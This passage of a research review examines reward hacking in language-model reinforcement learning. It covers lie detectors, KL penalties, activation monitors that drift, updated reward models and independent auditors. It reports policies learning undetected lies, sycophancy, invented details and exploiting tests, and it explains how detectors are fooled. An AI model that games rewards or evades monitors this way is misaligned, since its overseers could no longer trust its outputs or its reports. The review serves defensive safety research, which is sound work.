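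The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detection rate of about 70%, increasing the penalty brought deception close to zero, while at $\beta$ below 0.05 about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With a detection rate of about 90%, changing the penalty made much less difference. The penalty encouraged honesty because the reference model was honest. Beigi and colleagues' value of 0.05 isn't directly comparable, since the rewards in the lie-detector experiment spanned three points instead of one.

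A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate, presumably because the policy could learn from it more precisely which lies would succeed. Deception showed no clear trend with model size, although the largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a training method with little exploration, and a strong penalty for diverging from an honest reference model. They also advise keeping a separate monitor that isn't used in training. Beigi and colleagues' auditor barely meets the 90% threshold if its published error rates are representative, but its AUC suggests that those rates are optimistic.

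### How strongly to penalise suspicious answers

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the detector directly affected the reward during reinforcement learning. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop cheating. Stronger ones reduced it, with a correlation of −0.65 between the detector's influence on the reward and the share of runs that cheated. But the policy also has more to gain from exploiting a detector with more influence. Under the heaviest penalty, which increased in proportion to the detector's suspicion score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

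Detectors that read the policy's own activations have another weakness, because those activations change as the policy trains. Wong and colleagues measured this drift by giving the same answers to the original and trained models and comparing the detector's scores. In runs with an ordinary penalty, cheating became common before the drift appeared. The auditor avoids the drift because it reads a frozen reward model, but a policy can still learn to write answers that the auditor misjudges.

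Discarding the flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented the drift, though some policies still learned to cheat. This didn't help when the detector was a language model that read the answers. For those judges, capability mattered more. Four judges did about equally well on a fixed test before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Policies trained with the best judge solved 19.4% of the coding problems, compared with 12.7% with the standard judge. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped one model and hurt another.

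A detector trained on cheats from three earlier runs in the same coding environment did much better. None of the runs that repeated the original training order learned to cheat, and the detector also suppressed cheating when the order changed. But the activations in the new runs drifted about as much as they had with the ordinary detector. A detector can therefore become less reliable even while the cheating rate stays low.

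Wong and colleagues then combined a more sensitive threshold, easier training problems, and either a stronger judge or the removal of flagged answers. In medical chat, a policy could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The improved methods cut this behaviour by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by about one point with the activation detector.

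The same approach had mixed results for short biographies, where a policy could get a higher reward by inventing details. The improved judge cut invention by 86 points, but the activation detector cut it by only 9. That detector had caught 68% of bad answers in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the policy began to cheat. The researchers tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and each environment had a known loophole. Building a detector for an unknown loophole would be harder.

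### Letting the defender keep learning

One response is to update the defender as the policy changes. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cooper* with a reward model for mathematics. The reward model is given the correct final answer to each problem, and was right 89.4% of the time on a standard test. But when they froze it and trained a policy against it, the reward jumped to nearly its maximum after about 120 steps, while accuracy on test problems collapsed.

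The next table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Automatic answer checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Reward model updated with the policy | 58.0 | 42.7 |

At each step, Hong and colleagues update the reward model with a correct answer from the policy and an incorrect version of it written by another model. An automatic checker confirms that the first is correct and the second is not. The checker misses 37% of correct answers, often because it can't read their format, but 96% of the answers it accepts are correct. This gives the reward model reliable new examples without human labelling.

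Updating the reward model prevented the collapse but hardly changed its accuracy on the standard test, so a fixed test is a poor predictor of whether a reward model will keep working during training. The benefit over using the checker alone was also only about half a percentage point. Most of the protection seems to come from access to correct answers, which aren't available for sycophancy and padding.

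*CoRe* (2026) makes a similar argument about video generation. It argues that a frozen reward model's main fault is its lack of training on the unusual outputs that optimisation produces, not its initial inaccuracy. It proposes updating the reward model as the generator changes.

The updates still need an outside source of truth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites URPO, a system in which a model's self-generated reward signals often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and concludes that outside human preference data remains necessary.

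Those outside labels are the main difficulty for the auditor. Beigi and colleagues' selection rule could pick likely cheats from the policy's answers, as it does from the hacker's, so the auditor could be updated without a person labeling every answer. But the rule misses some cheats and wrongly selects some good answers. If the policy trained against an auditor that kept learning from this rule, the rule's mistakes would gradually shape both models. Updating the auditor would also change the reward for the same answer from one step to the next.

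As a compromise, developers could freeze the auditor for a stretch of training, then attack it with a new hacker that starts from the current policy. They could update the auditor on the confirmed cheats before training resumes. The reward would stay stable between updates, and the auditor would be tested against an adversary as capable as the policy. Beigi and colleagues don't test this schedule, and it would repeat a compute-intensive part of the process, since their training already takes about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

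### Checks outside the reward

A second auditor that never affects the reward can help show when the policy has learned to exploit the first. If the training auditor's estimates rise while the second one's fall, developers have reason to stop and inspect the answers. But the second auditor may miss the same exploits as the first. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A second auditor is likely to be more useful if it differs from the first in both its training data and its input, for example a text-based judge alongside an auditor that reads activations.

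Developers also have to limit how they use it. If they train $n$ policies and keep the one that the second auditor likes best, they are optimising against that auditor too. Gao and colleagues give the KL divergence caused by choosing the best of $n$ independent samples as

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For a choice among ten independent training runs, this is about 1.4, which is fairly mild pressure. Adding the second auditor's estimate to the reward would apply far more pressure and leave developers without an independent check.

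Where the truth is available, checking a sample of answers against it is more reliable. Hidden tests can check code, and questions with known answers can reveal sycophancy. The sample can be small once a cheat is common. If 5% of answers are cheats, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one, and if 1% are, the chance is 63%. Training that spreads an undetected cheat therefore also makes it easier to find, provided the check can recognise the cheat and doesn't rely on the auditor.

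These checks also show when to stop training. The proxy reward can't, because it may keep rising after true performance has started to fall. A fixed number of steps won't suit every task either. In Beigi and colleagues' runs without the gate, true performance diverged from the proxy reward earliest in the coding task, and only after long training in the sycophancy task. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping in their experiments, but they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

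Their curve declines gradually, which suggests that stopping somewhat early loses little performance. In the coding task, however, Beigi and colleagues saw true performance drop sharply below the starting model's once the policy learned to exploit the tests. For a task like this, developers would need to run hidden tests often and save earlier versions of the policy, so that they can return to one from before the drop.
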